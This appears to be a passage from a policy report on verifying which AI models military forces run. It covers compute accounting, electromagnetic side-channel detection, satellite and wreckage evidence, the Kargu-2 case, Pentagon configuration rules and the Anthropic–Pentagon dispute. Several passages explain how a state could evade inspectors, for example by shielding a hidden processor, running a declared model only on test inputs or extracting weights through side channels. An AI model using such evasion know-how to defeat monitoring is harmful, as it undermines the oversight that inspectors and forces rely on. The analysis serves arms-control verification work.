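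Military use may also be too small for compute accounting to detect. A language model with 200 billion weights does about two operations per weight for each token, or 400 billion in total. Reading 10,000 intelligence reports of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is less than three hours of work for one chip at 40 per cent utilisation. In practice several chips would share the work, but the total chip time would be similar.

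An inspector who monitored the training of an on-board model would know which data the host used and have the hash of the finished model. The inspector might also supply the random numbers used in training, to guard against a backdoor. A later check on the drone could then compare its model with the one whose training the inspector had monitored.

Monitoring a data centre does not show what happens to a model file after it leaves. Cankaya's taps would hash the outgoing file along with all other traffic, so the inspector might know that a model had left but not which weapons received it. The host could then convert the model for another processor or fine-tune it elsewhere. Shavit accepts that people can copy a trained model undetectably and run it on ordinary graphics cards, and the scheme does not try to prevent this.

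Baker and colleagues mention that encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can read them might stop copies from escaping. A weapon without such a chip could use the model only over a radio link, which an enemy could jam. To run the model on board, the weapon would need its own chip with a key, and the inspector would again depend on attestation by hardware in the host's possession.

### How little computing a detector needs

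Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They list restrictions on military models among the rules that inspectors might check, but note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

Armed forces rarely publish what it takes to train their detectors, but the amount is easy to estimate. A detector with three million weights needs roughly eight billion operations to process a picture, and about three times as many to learn from one. COCO, a public collection that researchers often use to train detectors, has about 118,000 training pictures. Going through all of them 300 times, which is a typical number, takes:

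3 × 8 billion × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

The table compares this with other jobs, assuming a single chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Job | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the detector on 5,000 pictures of a new vehicle, 50 times each | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 15 seconds |
| Training the detector from scratch | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ | 35 minutes |
| A job of 10²⁰ operations | 10²⁰ | 70 hours |
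| Training GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 25 years |
| Running 2,000 chips for two months | 4 × 10²⁴ | 330 years |
| Training a frontier model of 2024 | 10²⁵ | 790 years |

The figure for frontier models is from Wasil and colleagues. The training times for the detector are optimistic, because a large chip training a small network has to wait for images to load and would probably reach much lower utilisation. Even if training took ten times as long, it would finish in under six hours.

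One chip takes 70 hours to perform 10²⁰ operations, enough to train the small detector from scratch more than a hundred times. Suppose an inspector can account for 99 per cent of the work that 2,000 chips do in two months, which would be very precise for a method based on power use. The unaccounted-for 1 per cent would be enough for about 400 jobs of 10²⁰ operations, or to train nearly 50,000 small detectors.

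Snapshots would do little better. If a chip takes one every ten days on average, a 70-hour job has only a 25 per cent chance of leaving any trace, even if inspectors later examine every chip. For a 35-minute job the chance is about one in 400. More frequent snapshots would help, but each one interrupts the chip and may hold up all the others working on the same job.

A host could train the detector without a data centre. A gaming graphics card running at a tenth of the speed would take about six hours. Shavit says the scheme does not cover small-scale training, and gives vision models for terrorist drones as an example of the harm such training could do. Extending the scheme to cover it would require inspectors to monitor people's personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable.

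### Whether limits on computing suit military AI

If computing power determined how dangerous a military model was, states could limit the computing and worry less about identifying each model. Fujimoto and Benz argue that limits on military AI alone would be less contentious than limits on all AI, because they would burden civilian companies less. They also suggest that computing power may track particular risks more closely in military AI than elsewhere, and they want researchers to test this hypothesis for autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If it holds, they would like participating countries to build tamper-resistant systems to monitor the computing that goes into military AI.

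Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on chips are effective mainly before a model's training is finished. Chips are physical, and training a leading model takes a great many of them, so controls can work at that stage even if a violator obtains some. Running a trained model takes much less computing, and someone may publish or steal its weights. Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA language model in 2023, but it soon leaked onto an internet forum. Developers released open equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E within 15 months of the originals.

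Training a model to a given standard also takes less computing over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. That is twelve halvings, or a factor of about 4,000. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow better models each year.

The hypothesis seems most plausible for large models that help officers plan operations, since more computing generally makes such models more capable. It is much less convincing for small drones, because the harm a drone can do depends heavily on its warhead, its range, how many others fly with it and whether a person has to approve the attack. Lowering a drone's threshold for attacking also requires no training.

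Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments may need to control exports of trained models as well as chips, but only models that took more than a certain amount of computing to train. A detector that takes half an hour to train would fall far below any threshold a government is likely to set.

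## What sensors, satellites and wreckage reveal

Training a small detector takes so little computing that inspectors will probably miss it, so they may have to examine the weapon itself. A working processor gives off radio waves and draws a varying current. Measuring these close to the processor reveals the most about its software but usually requires the host's consent. Inspectors observing from a distance need no permission but learn much less. They can see how quickly a drone reacts in flight and how many others fly with it. If the drone comes down, a rival can recover the hardware and open it up without the host's consent.

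### How a processor's emissions reflect its program

A transistor draws a little current each time it switches, and how many switch at once depends on the instruction and its data. The changing current makes the circuit board's wires act as weak antennas. Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) explain in *IDEA* that much of the useful signal lies near the frequency of the processor's clock, the steady pulse that times its operations. The program varies the strength of that signal, much as a voice does on AM radio.

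Programs spend much of their time in loops. If each pass through a loop takes T seconds, the signal has extra peaks 1/T hertz above and below the clock frequency. A one-microsecond loop produces peaks one megahertz away. Adding instructions makes each pass longer and moves the peaks closer to the clock frequency. Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2019), in *REMOTE*, added a few malicious lines to the program that controls a soldering iron's temperature. One peak, normally 2.41 megahertz from the clock frequency, moved 94 kilohertz closer, which means each pass took about 4 per cent longer.

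### The IDEA experiment

Mittelsteadt cites Khan and colleagues' experiment as evidence that a sensor can detect injected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. Their method works like this:

1. They record a clean device running trusted programs on many different inputs, and cut the signal into overlapping snippets of 5 microseconds, about 250 ticks of the clock.
2. They group similar snippets and keep one typical example of each group. These examples form a dictionary of normal behaviour.
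3. They then monitor a device and replace each new snippet with the closest match in the dictionary.
4. They square the difference between the real signal and this reconstruction, average it over about 40 microseconds, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

In the main test, a small board with a simple processor ran three short programs while an antenna one to three metres away picked up its emissions. Of 2,009 runs, 424 included malicious code, which sent a burst of network packets, encrypted 16 bytes of data, or altered the program.

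The 99 per cent figure comes from Khan and colleagues' main measure, the chance that a randomly chosen infected run looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen clean one. That chance was above 99.5 per cent for the packets and the encryption. Altered programs, which most resemble what a cheating host would do, were harder to detect. Catching all of them meant false alarms in up to 1 per cent of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12 per cent for the third. Only 22 runs contained such an alteration, so these rates are uncertain.

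Detection also became much less reliable as noise increased. When the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise, the chance of ranking an infected run above a clean one was 99.6 per cent. When it was about three times as strong, the chance was 67 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent from guessing. This rules out listening from the ground to a drone in flight, because a signal at 500 metres is nearly 28,000 times weaker than at three metres, even with nothing in the way.

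A drone's mission computer would be harder to monitor than the test board, even at close range. The dictionary has to cover nearly every path through the program, and a program with twenty nested yes-or-no choices can have over a million paths. Khan and colleagues left multi-core processors to later research and did not test a neural network. Their method is also poorly suited to detecting some of the simplest ways to cheat. For example, lowering a drone's threshold for attacking adds no instructions, so the drone would still be running code already in the dictionary.

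### Telling one neural network from another

Networks of different designs do different sequences of arithmetic, which makes them fairly easy to tell apart. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 well-known image networks on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and drones. The patterns and running times differed enough for one recording to identify the design. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers held a probe directly above the chip, slowed its graphics processor to 76 megahertz, trained and tested their classifier on the same device, and assumed that the device was running one of the 15 networks.

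They also made eight versions of each design with different random weights, so their classifier had to learn to ignore the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) likewise looked for patterns that many models share, so that their power sensor could recognise the training of unfamiliar language models. Such methods might reveal that a host has replaced its declared detector with one of another design, but they would probably miss a fine-tuned copy, which has the same design.

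Fine-tuning slightly alters the current a chip draws, and Paul and Zuzak (2025) used this in *Michscan* to detect changes in a network's weights. They measured the current drawn by a simple microcontroller while it ran each of four small networks. For each network, they recorded 500 runs on one test input before any tampering, then compared later runs with those recordings. The input stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the current pointed to a change in the network or the device.

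Using five runs each time, the method flagged all 1,200 altered networks and none of the 400 unaltered cases. Some alterations changed only four weights in the last layer, and the method missed most of these when it used only three runs. In a separate test, it detected changes to a single bit.

This is the best evidence so far that a physical measurement can confirm a model's identity, but the chip tested was far simpler than a drone's mission computer. The method also requires wiring the sensor into the power supply and running the agreed test input on the device. A host that recognises the input could run the declared model on it and use another model for everything else. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that a failing component or a change in the surroundings could also trigger an alarm.

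The method is designed for a customer who has bought a sealed network and cannot see its weights. A force whose contractor treats the weights as a trade secret is in the same position. It could record the electrical current when it accepts the drone, then repeat the test on the ground later to check whether anyone has changed the model.

A rival's sensor might extract the model's weights instead of only checking them. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found in *Kraken* that signals from a graphics processor leak information one metre away, even through glass. However, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that nobody can yet recover all of a network's exact weights under realistic conditions. In their simulations with realistic noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million recordings. At thirty frames a second, a sensor fixed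 beside a drone's processor would need about 93 hours of operation to make ten million recordings, and the rival would also need to know which images the drone was processing.

This only partly reassures the host. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy takes far fewer recordings than an exact one, and the approximate copy may be good enough to design decoys that fool the original. A host would therefore want to limit what an inspector's sensor can store, as it would with an information barrier.

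### A sensor that learns a weapon's normal emissions

Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a radio sensor to a weapon that inspectors have already checked. The sensor would record the weapon's usual emissions and, when it detected an unfamiliar pattern, alert inspectors, who would then return to investigate. He considers emissions far too imprecise to identify an algorithm directly, because a computer does many things at once and the signals overlap. He sees this as an advantage, since the sensor could reveal that something had changed without exposing the code.

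He also lists several possible problems. Chips' emissions change as they wear, and power lines or radar jammers could make a drone look abnormal whenever it entered a new area. The sensor has to sit where no shielding blocks the signal, and a neural network's emissions may vary with the images it processes. Design changes by the host would also set off the alarm.

Laboratory work suggests that engineers can manage some of this variation. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues trained their system on one circuit board and used it to monitor 30 of the same type. Small differences in clock speed caused false alarms in nearly every clean run on 13 of the boards, but correcting for them eliminated the false alarms. In a 24-hour test, accuracy without the correction fell for hours when the building's thermostat changed the room temperature, although the clock had shifted by less than one part in a million.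 A drone leaving a heated hangar in winter would undergo a much larger temperature change. *Utilizing electromagnetic emanations for out-of-band detection of unknown attack code in a programmable logic controller* reports 98 per cent accuracy across 16 industrial controllers, with training recordings made months before or after the tests. This result is encouraging about the effects of wear, but industrial controllers repeat a narrow set of tasks and do not have to operate near jammers.

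Legitimate updates are a harder problem because each one may require a new dictionary. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues warn that users must first make sure the device is clean, and suggest attestation as one way to do so. But an inspector who trusted the attestation would have less need for the sensor. A new dictionary must also cover everything the drone may legitimately do. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recordings for a data-centre chip, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. In another test, idling was missing from the main recordings but present in those used to set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose so high that the monitor raised no alarm during permitted work but also missed all the hidden training.

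Even rare false alarms add up across a fleet. If one flight in a thousand set off the sensor by mistake, a thousand drones each flying once a day would produce about one false alarm a day. A military checking its own drones could send a technician each time, but a rival state would have to send inspectors to a foreign base, and it might start ignoring the alerts after a few wasted visits.

A simpler use of emissions might be to look for a hidden second computer, which attestation cannot reveal. Each processor emits signals at its own clock frequency, so an undeclared one might show up as an extra peak when an inspector switches on the drone and scans its emissions. The host could hide that processor by shielding it, matching its clock frequency to that of a declared processor, or keeping it off during the visit. Nobody seems to have tested such a scan on a weapon.

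### What satellites and radar can show

In images from the sharpest commercial satellites, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. An American Reaper drone, with a 20-metre wingspan, is more than 60 pixels across, which is enough to recognise the type. A small quadcopter may fill a single pixel. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and can show when vehicles arrive or leave. Both kinds of satellite can find runways, hangars and the large dish antennas through which operators control distant drones.

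Lamberth and Scharre note that states relied on their own intelligence to check compliance with the SALT I, SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties. Updating a weapon's AI model, however, changes nothing visible in satellite images. A dish antenna shows that a base can send commands over long distances, but not whether a particular drone waits for them.

Some aircraft and satellites can also locate radio transmitters. A drone that attacks without radio traffic might be choosing its own target, or a pilot might be controlling it by cable. Both sides in Ukraine now fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, through which a pilot sees and steers. Radio traffic is weak evidence that a pilot is choosing the target, because a drone that has a link may not need it.

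Satellite images are more useful for inspecting the data centres that run remote models. An inspector can roughly estimate how much power a site can use from its buildings, substations and cooling equipment. Each Nvidia H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run around 70,000 chips. The inspector could compare that estimate with the number the host has declared. The images would not show which models the chips run, and a small data centre inside an ordinary office building or military base might go unnoticed.

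### Reaction time and swarm size

Kallenborn suggests looking for autonomy in how weapons behave. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and longer to choose between several responses. A video link adds more delay. If a drone responds to a new event within a tenth of a second, nobody can have approved that response.

A response faster than a human pilot's might still be harmless. The drone could be dodging a tree, steadying itself in a gust or following a moving truck that its pilot chose. The observer has to time the choice of target, but may not know when the drone first saw the target. A host could also program its drones to wait a second before attacking. They would lose some of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive, but the delay would matter little against a parked vehicle.

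Large numbers of drones are another possible sign of autonomy. Kallenborn thinks people probably could not individually control or coordinate hundreds of drones in a true swarm. But he adds that the drones may instead be following GPS routes programmed before launch. Thousands of drones do this in light shows. Arms controllers have shown little concern about this kind of autonomy, because a person chose the destination. The drones may also have many pilots. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded over a million drones, so large numbers are weak evidence that machines are choosing the targets.

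Kallenborn therefore gives more weight to how a swarm responds to unexpected events. Suppose a truck moves 200 metres after a drone takes off, and the drone still hits it. A drone on a fixed route would have missed, but a remote pilot could have steered it to the truck. If jamming had cut every link before the truck moved, the drone must have found or followed the truck by itself. Even then, a person might have picked that truck while the link was working. A defender with good radar and radio recordings could sometimes rule out the explanations that don't involve autonomy.

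The remaining evidence would show that some on-board program guided the attack, but not which one. Two versions of the same detector would usually produce the same flight path, so an observer could tell them apart only by witnessing a case that they handled differently. A rival can therefore learn something from a weapon's behaviour about whether it is autonomous, but almost nothing about whether it carries the declared model.

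### Limits on what inspectors can see

Because software is hard to observe, Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could limit a weapon's size, weight, endurance, payload or warhead instead. If governments feared swarms of small drones that attack people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Several Cold War treaties likewise limited whole classes of missiles, including those with conventional warheads.

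The drawback is that such a ban also covers many weapons that worry nobody. It would prohibit drones whose pilots pick every target as well as drones that pick their own. Lamberth and Scharre find that absolute bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. But they also find that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons with little military value, and small armed drones have become central to the war in Ukraine.

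Their other suggestion is to regulate visible behaviour. States could agree, for example, on how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels, or how an armed one should signal before it uses force. A ship could run any software as long as it followed the rules. This works only where others can see the behaviour, which excludes AI in nuclear command and control. An update could also change the behaviour overnight, so past compliance would not guarantee that a ship will keep following the rules.

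A faulty detector could also end mutual restraint by accident, because the other side would have no quick way to tell a fault from a deliberate act. Something similar happened in 1940, when Britain and Germany were both holding back from bombing cities. German crews flew off course and hit central London, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed.

### What wreckage has yielded

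Wars now leave large numbers of drones on the ground. Kallenborn notes that investigators may recover flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video from them. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research trace the parts to their makers. Commercial drones are easier to examine because investigators may have reference copies of their software. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

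Published examinations from Ukraine have mostly identified hardware. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, listed the foreign parts in a Russian Lancet drone, including an Nvidia Jetson TX2, an older relative of the module in the V2U. Such a part shows that a weapon could run a capable detector, but not which detector it actually ran.

Flight logs have settled some disputes about where a drone came from. In 2014, South Korean and American investigators read the flight computers of three small drones that had crashed in South Korea. The stored coordinates showed that all three had taken off from North Korea and were programmed to return there. Such logs can show a drone's route, and perhaps whether the operator's link was working at the moment of attack, but they identify the AI model only if the designers chose to record it.

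Nobody appears to have publicly reported reading a targeting model's weights. An intelligence agency may have done so, but it would have good reason to keep this secret, because the owner would replace the model after finding out.

If the storage chip survived and its contents were not encrypted, examiners could copy the model file, compute its hash and compare it with a hash the host had declared. They would not need permission or have to trust the host's equipment. This would be better evidence than most cooperative inspections could offer, but only for one drone. A supplier could use the same method to find out whether its model had ended up in a weapon.

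But a rival would struggle to convince others of what it found. If the file's hash differed from the declared one, the host could say the rival had planted the file. A match would be more persuasive, because the rival could not have made a file to fit the declared hash. A mismatch would be much stronger evidence if the file carried the host's digital signature, as software for secure boot often does.

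Wrecks are also a biased sample, because examiners get the drones that malfunctioned, went off course or failed to explode. A host could keep a secret model from examiners by loading it only onto munitions that reliably destroy themselves.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Much about the best-known allegation of an autonomous attack remains unproved. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020, and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish munition with four rotors. The panel said that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. According to Kallenborn, Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could field the technology.

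The panel's sentence about the attacks lists larger armed drones and other munitions alongside the Kargu-2, so it doesn't establish which weapon hit whom. The phrase "remotely engaged" could describe an ordinary attack by a pilot. If a Kargu-2 did strike someone, the operator might have chosen the target and left only the final approach to the software. The published report contained no flight log, video or software that would show which of these happened.

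Wreckage could confirm that the munition was in Libya, and its maker's descriptions could suggest its capabilities. Neither would show which mode it was in during a particular attack. A sealed record might have shown whether a person gave the order, but no agreement required anyone to keep one.

The answer may matter less under the definition that the chair of the experts' group in Geneva put on record in September 2026, because that definition concerns what a system can do. A Kargu-2 that could select and attack targets by itself would be an autonomous weapon even if its operator had chosen every target in Libya. But the public evidence does not show which software version it was running or what that version could do.

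## What armed forces and suppliers can confirm in practice

Armed forces have daily access to their own weapons and can check which software is on them. Whoever launched a Kargu-2 in Libya, for example, could have checked and recorded its software version beforehand. A force also needs good records of which version its testers approved, what engineers did to the file afterwards and which units loaded the result. Suppliers are in a weaker position. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over what limits a supplier may place on military use of its model.

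### From approval to the fielded unit

Engineers call this bookkeeping configuration management. For a small drone's detector, it could work like this:

1. Developers store every version of the weights, code and settings under a version number, with a hash of each file.
2. Testers try one version, and an official approves it.
3. A build system packages the approved files and signs the package with the force's secret key.
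4. A technician loads the package onto a drone, which checks the signature and refuses the package if it is invalid.
5. The drone reports the hash of what it loaded, and the technician's computer adds it to the record for that drone's serial number.

The last step is still necessary after the signature check, because a valid signature shows only that the force approved the file at some point. A technician can load last winter's model by mistake, and the drone will accept it because the model's signature is still valid. Designers can prevent this by making the drone refuse any version older than the one it has, but a force also wants to be able to go back quickly when an update turns out badly.

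The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) sets the Pentagon's current software rules, which took effect on 8 September. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) The rules cover nearly all the department's software except early research, and developers must address the ability to roll back, among other things. Software on the department's systems must come with machine-readable evidence of its components and how its developers built it, including a chain of custody that others can check cryptographically.

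A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. US guidance from 2025 added a field for each component's hash, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025). Under a 2026 revision, ExecutiveGov reported, the list also covers components inside other components, and its authors should distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding. That would help a force whose contractor treats its model's weights as a trade secret, because the list would at least show that something was missing. But the revision sets minimum requirements for software in general, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cautions that AI systems "may require additional elements". For example, a list might name every code library in a drone's detection program but leave out the weights.

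The Pentagon's rules also require a record of the AI models, versions and important datasets "used to generate or test software". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, described this as a transparency measure. Read literally, the requirement covers the AI assistant that wrote a drone's guidance code, but not the detector that the code runs. The detector's weights get their own record only if the force treats them as software under the general rules.

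### When a change requires a new test

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department ninety days to update it. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to apply.

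Under that text, any change to a weapon after its first operational tests must go through "appropriate" checking and testing to make sure critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new operating states. A drone's states might be "searching", "tracking" and "armed". If an update alters how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

This trigger works better for ordinary code than for neural networks. If engineers fine-tune a detector to recognise a new vehicle, the drone still goes from searching to tracking to armed, and only the images that cause it to do so change. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the fine-tuning might not set off this specific trigger.

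Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive does not define a substantial difference. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator are exempt, as are several kinds of defensive system. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

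Small updates can add up. If each monthly update changes a detector's verdict on 1 per cent of the test pictures, after a year the detector could disagree with the approved version on up to 12 per cent. To notice this, the force has to keep the test pictures and the model file its senior officials approved, and compare every new version with that file.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one area can make it worse in places where it was never field-tested, even if its training data covered them. Retesting only on new pictures would miss this. A detector that engineers have adjusted all winter for snow in eastern Europe should be tested on the desert pictures again before anyone sends it to a desert.

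But the directive also requires officials to confirm, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour. This is sensible, but it means that the US military deliberately buys weapons whose models it can change quickly, and then has to test the changes just as quickly.

The directive applies to weapon systems, and a remote model that recommends targets may not count as one. Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that the directive should cover software that selects targets and commands weapons, as well as drones and munitions. Until it does, a new version of a targeting model at headquarters could change what a drone attacks without triggering the directive's tests for the drone. The general software rules would still apply to the remote model.

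### Little public evidence on how well this works

Nobody seems to have published an audit comparing the models in a sample of fielded weapons with the approved versions. The closest evidence concerns inventories and paperwork. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had no complete plan for making its inventory of AI activities accurate. Armed forces can hardly confirm which model versions their systems run if they don't know which systems contain AI.

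Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed two hypothetical projects, one with AI and one without, through the planning documents and decisions that the Pentagon's software purchasing route requires. The rules supported cybersecurity and modular software development well, but gave weak or no direction on how to trace a model, when to retrain it, or what to do if its performance declines. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but project offices had to find and interpret it themselves. Lugo and Davis used documents collected by November 2025, so the September 2026 rules may have improved matters. They also examined the written rules, and a careful project office may do more than those rules require.

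The September rules say that forces must continuously monitor how well AI performs while it is in use, which may be difficult. *Test Design Policies and Practices* (Beyrodt, 2023), a set of slides from August 2023 by a test design director, calls continuous operational testing of systems with AI "not executable". The slides instead put AI regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did, into the follow-on tests after a system's first operational test. The two positions are compatible, because monitoring a few performance figures is easier than running a full operational test. But a drone that explodes on its target does not send back confirmation that it identified the target correctly.

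Outsiders cannot tell how often the directive's strictest provision applies. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. After the 2023 revision, officials said they had started using the new process but would not discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

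### How one approved model becomes several files

A force that follows all these rules can still find that the hash its testers approved matches nothing on the drone. Developers usually train a detector on large data-centre chips and then convert it to run on a small one. Take a detector with three million weights:

| Stage | What the software does | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Saves each weight as a four-byte number | 12 MB |
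| Merging | Combines neighbouring steps of the calculation | Just under 12 MB |
| Rounding | Replaces each weight with a one-byte whole number | 3 MB |
| Compiling | Turns the network into instructions for the drone's chip | A few megabytes |
| Packaging | Encrypts the file with one drone's own key and signs it | A few megabytes |

If the network multiplies a value by 0.4 and then by 1.5, for example, the converter replaces the two steps with a single multiplication by 0.6 in the merging stage. The result is the same, but the file now contains different numbers.

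Rounding also changes the results. Suppose a layer has the weights 0.412, −0.873 and 1.270. The converter divides them by 0.01, so that the largest becomes 127, the highest value a signed byte can hold. It then rounds to whole numbers and stores 41, −87 and 127. When the drone multiplies these by 0.01, it gets 0.41, −0.87 and 1.27. The converter also has to choose a scale for the values that pass between layers. It often does this by running the network on a few hundred sample pictures, so an engineer who uses different samples gets a different file.

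The compiler may produce different files from the same input. TensorRT is Nvidia's compiler for its own chips, including the Jetson modules found in some Russian drones. It tries several ways of doing each calculation and keeps the fastest, so if two take nearly the same time, it may choose differently from one run to the next. If each drone has its own encryption key, the stored file also differs from drone to drone.

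These files all come from one trained model, but each has a different hash. *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* (Tzoumas, 2026), a white paper from Latent AI, warns of the same mismatch when engineers compress a model after inspection. Latent AI sells conversion software and so has an interest in the problem, but the mismatch follows directly from how such tools work.

The converted model usually behaves much like the original, but overall accuracy can hide differences. Suppose the original classifies 4,600 of 5,000 test pictures correctly. The converted version gets 20 of those wrong but corrects 18 of the original's mistakes, for a total of 4,598. Both scores round to 92 per cent, yet the two versions disagree on 38 pictures. Testers who want to know whether the earlier approval still holds should compare the versions picture by picture.

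### A record that connects the two hashes

To connect the approved model to the one on the drone, the force needs a signed record of each conversion. It should contain:

- the hashes of the file that went in and the file that came out
- the name, version and settings of each tool
- a hash of the sample pictures
- the type of chip and the version of its software
- the results of repeating the tests with the new file on the drone's own type of processor

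If the drone reports the hash of its compiled file, the force can look up that hash and follow the records back to the approved model. The drone should compute the hash after decrypting the file, so that all drones with the same version report the same value. The Pentagon's September rules already require a "verifiable history" of how developers build software. If the force counts converting the approved model into the compiled file as part of the build, that history could serve as the record.

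A signed record is only as reliable as whoever signed it, but a test authority can check a contractor's record by repeating the conversion. With the same tools, settings and sample pictures, it should usually be able to reproduce the rounded file exactly. To reproduce the compiled file, it may also need the timings that the compiler measured, which TensorRT can save and reuse. If the customer agreed to share the records, a supplier could use them to learn that a file with an unfamiliar hash came from its model. A rival state would have to trust the host's records or be allowed to repeat the conversion, which would mean seeing the weights.

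A simpler solution is to compile the model before testing and have testers approve the compiled file. This does not work with software that compiles the model on the drone when the drone first starts. In that case, the force has to approve the input file and the compiler, then run a set of test pictures through the compiled model on each drone.

### Versions multiply in wartime

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army found that the clock in its Patriot air-defence missile system became less accurate the longer a battery ran. It released corrected software on 16 February. The correction reached Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 26 February, a day after a Patriot battery there failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. For those ten days, the software in use at Dhahran was not the approved version.

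Many updates now travel over networks, but drones stored in crates do not receive them. There are also far more models to track. According to CSIS, Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. Automatic target recognition is already routine there. Developers on both sides say they change software within weeks as the enemy adapts, but neither side publishes how often it updates its targeting models.

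Suppose 40 of the 400 types carry a neural network, manufacturers release a new version of each network every month, and a drone spends up to three months between leaving the factory and flying. If nobody updates the stored drones, the force has about three versions of each network in stock, or 120 in all. If each type comes with two kinds of processor, that makes 240 compiled files, all of which may be legitimate.

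Expendable drones also make the problem temporary, because units use up the old versions. But unless someone records the version before launch, the evidence is lost with the drone. If a force uses 300,000 drones a month and reading each one's hash takes five seconds, this would take only about fourteen hours a day across the whole force. Persuading hundreds of units to use the same record is harder when their drones come from different makers. CSIS notes that every drone manufacturer in the United States supplies its own control software.

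The system that distributes updates is also a target. In July 2025 the makers of "1001", unofficial software that Russian units load onto Chinese DJI drones, said that hackers had broken into its distribution servers. An intruder who also obtained the signing key could send every drone a false update that would pass its signature check. A force can limit the damage by keeping the key on a separate machine and comparing hashes of the software in the field with its own record of approved versions.

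### What suppliers can see

Forces and suppliers each lack information that the other has. In Project Maven's early years, the Pentagon could see much of the source code from Google and the other companies involved, and it supplied its own drone video for training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Tzoumas that the government now learns little about how the most advanced models are trained or what their weights contain.

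What the supplier can see depends mostly on who runs the computer:

| Where the model runs | Can the supplier confirm which model runs? | Can it see what the model is used for? |
|---|---|---|
| On servers the supplier operates | Yes | It can see requests and answers, but not what people do with them |
| On a classified cloud, with help from the supplier's cleared staff | Yes, if those staff control the software | Only as much as the customer lets those staff see |
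| On the customer's own classified servers | Only from the customer's records or an attestation | No, unless the customer shares its records |
| Inside a contractor's product | Only with the contractor's help | Only what the contractor reports |
| On board a drone | Only from an attestation, shared conversion records or wreckage | Almost never |

Armed forces often get AI models through contractors' products. In 2024, for example, Anthropic agreed to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. In such an arrangement, the supplier's direct customer is another company, whose government contract may forbid it to say how officers use the product.

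A supplier could use attestation to confirm which model is running without learning any secrets. To find out what the model is used for, the supplier would need access to requests that may contain targets and intelligence reports, which is much harder for a military customer to accept.

### The Anthropic dispute and OpenAI's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude and make it available for "all lawful purposes", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026). It also labelled the company a supply chain risk. Just Security reports that the dispute concerned the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused and said it would challenge any such label in court, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*. Within hours,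 the Pentagon had agreed a deal with OpenAI.

The dispute was about permitted uses. Neither side's position depended on whether the Pentagon was secretly running a different model, so better evidence of the model's identity would not have settled it.

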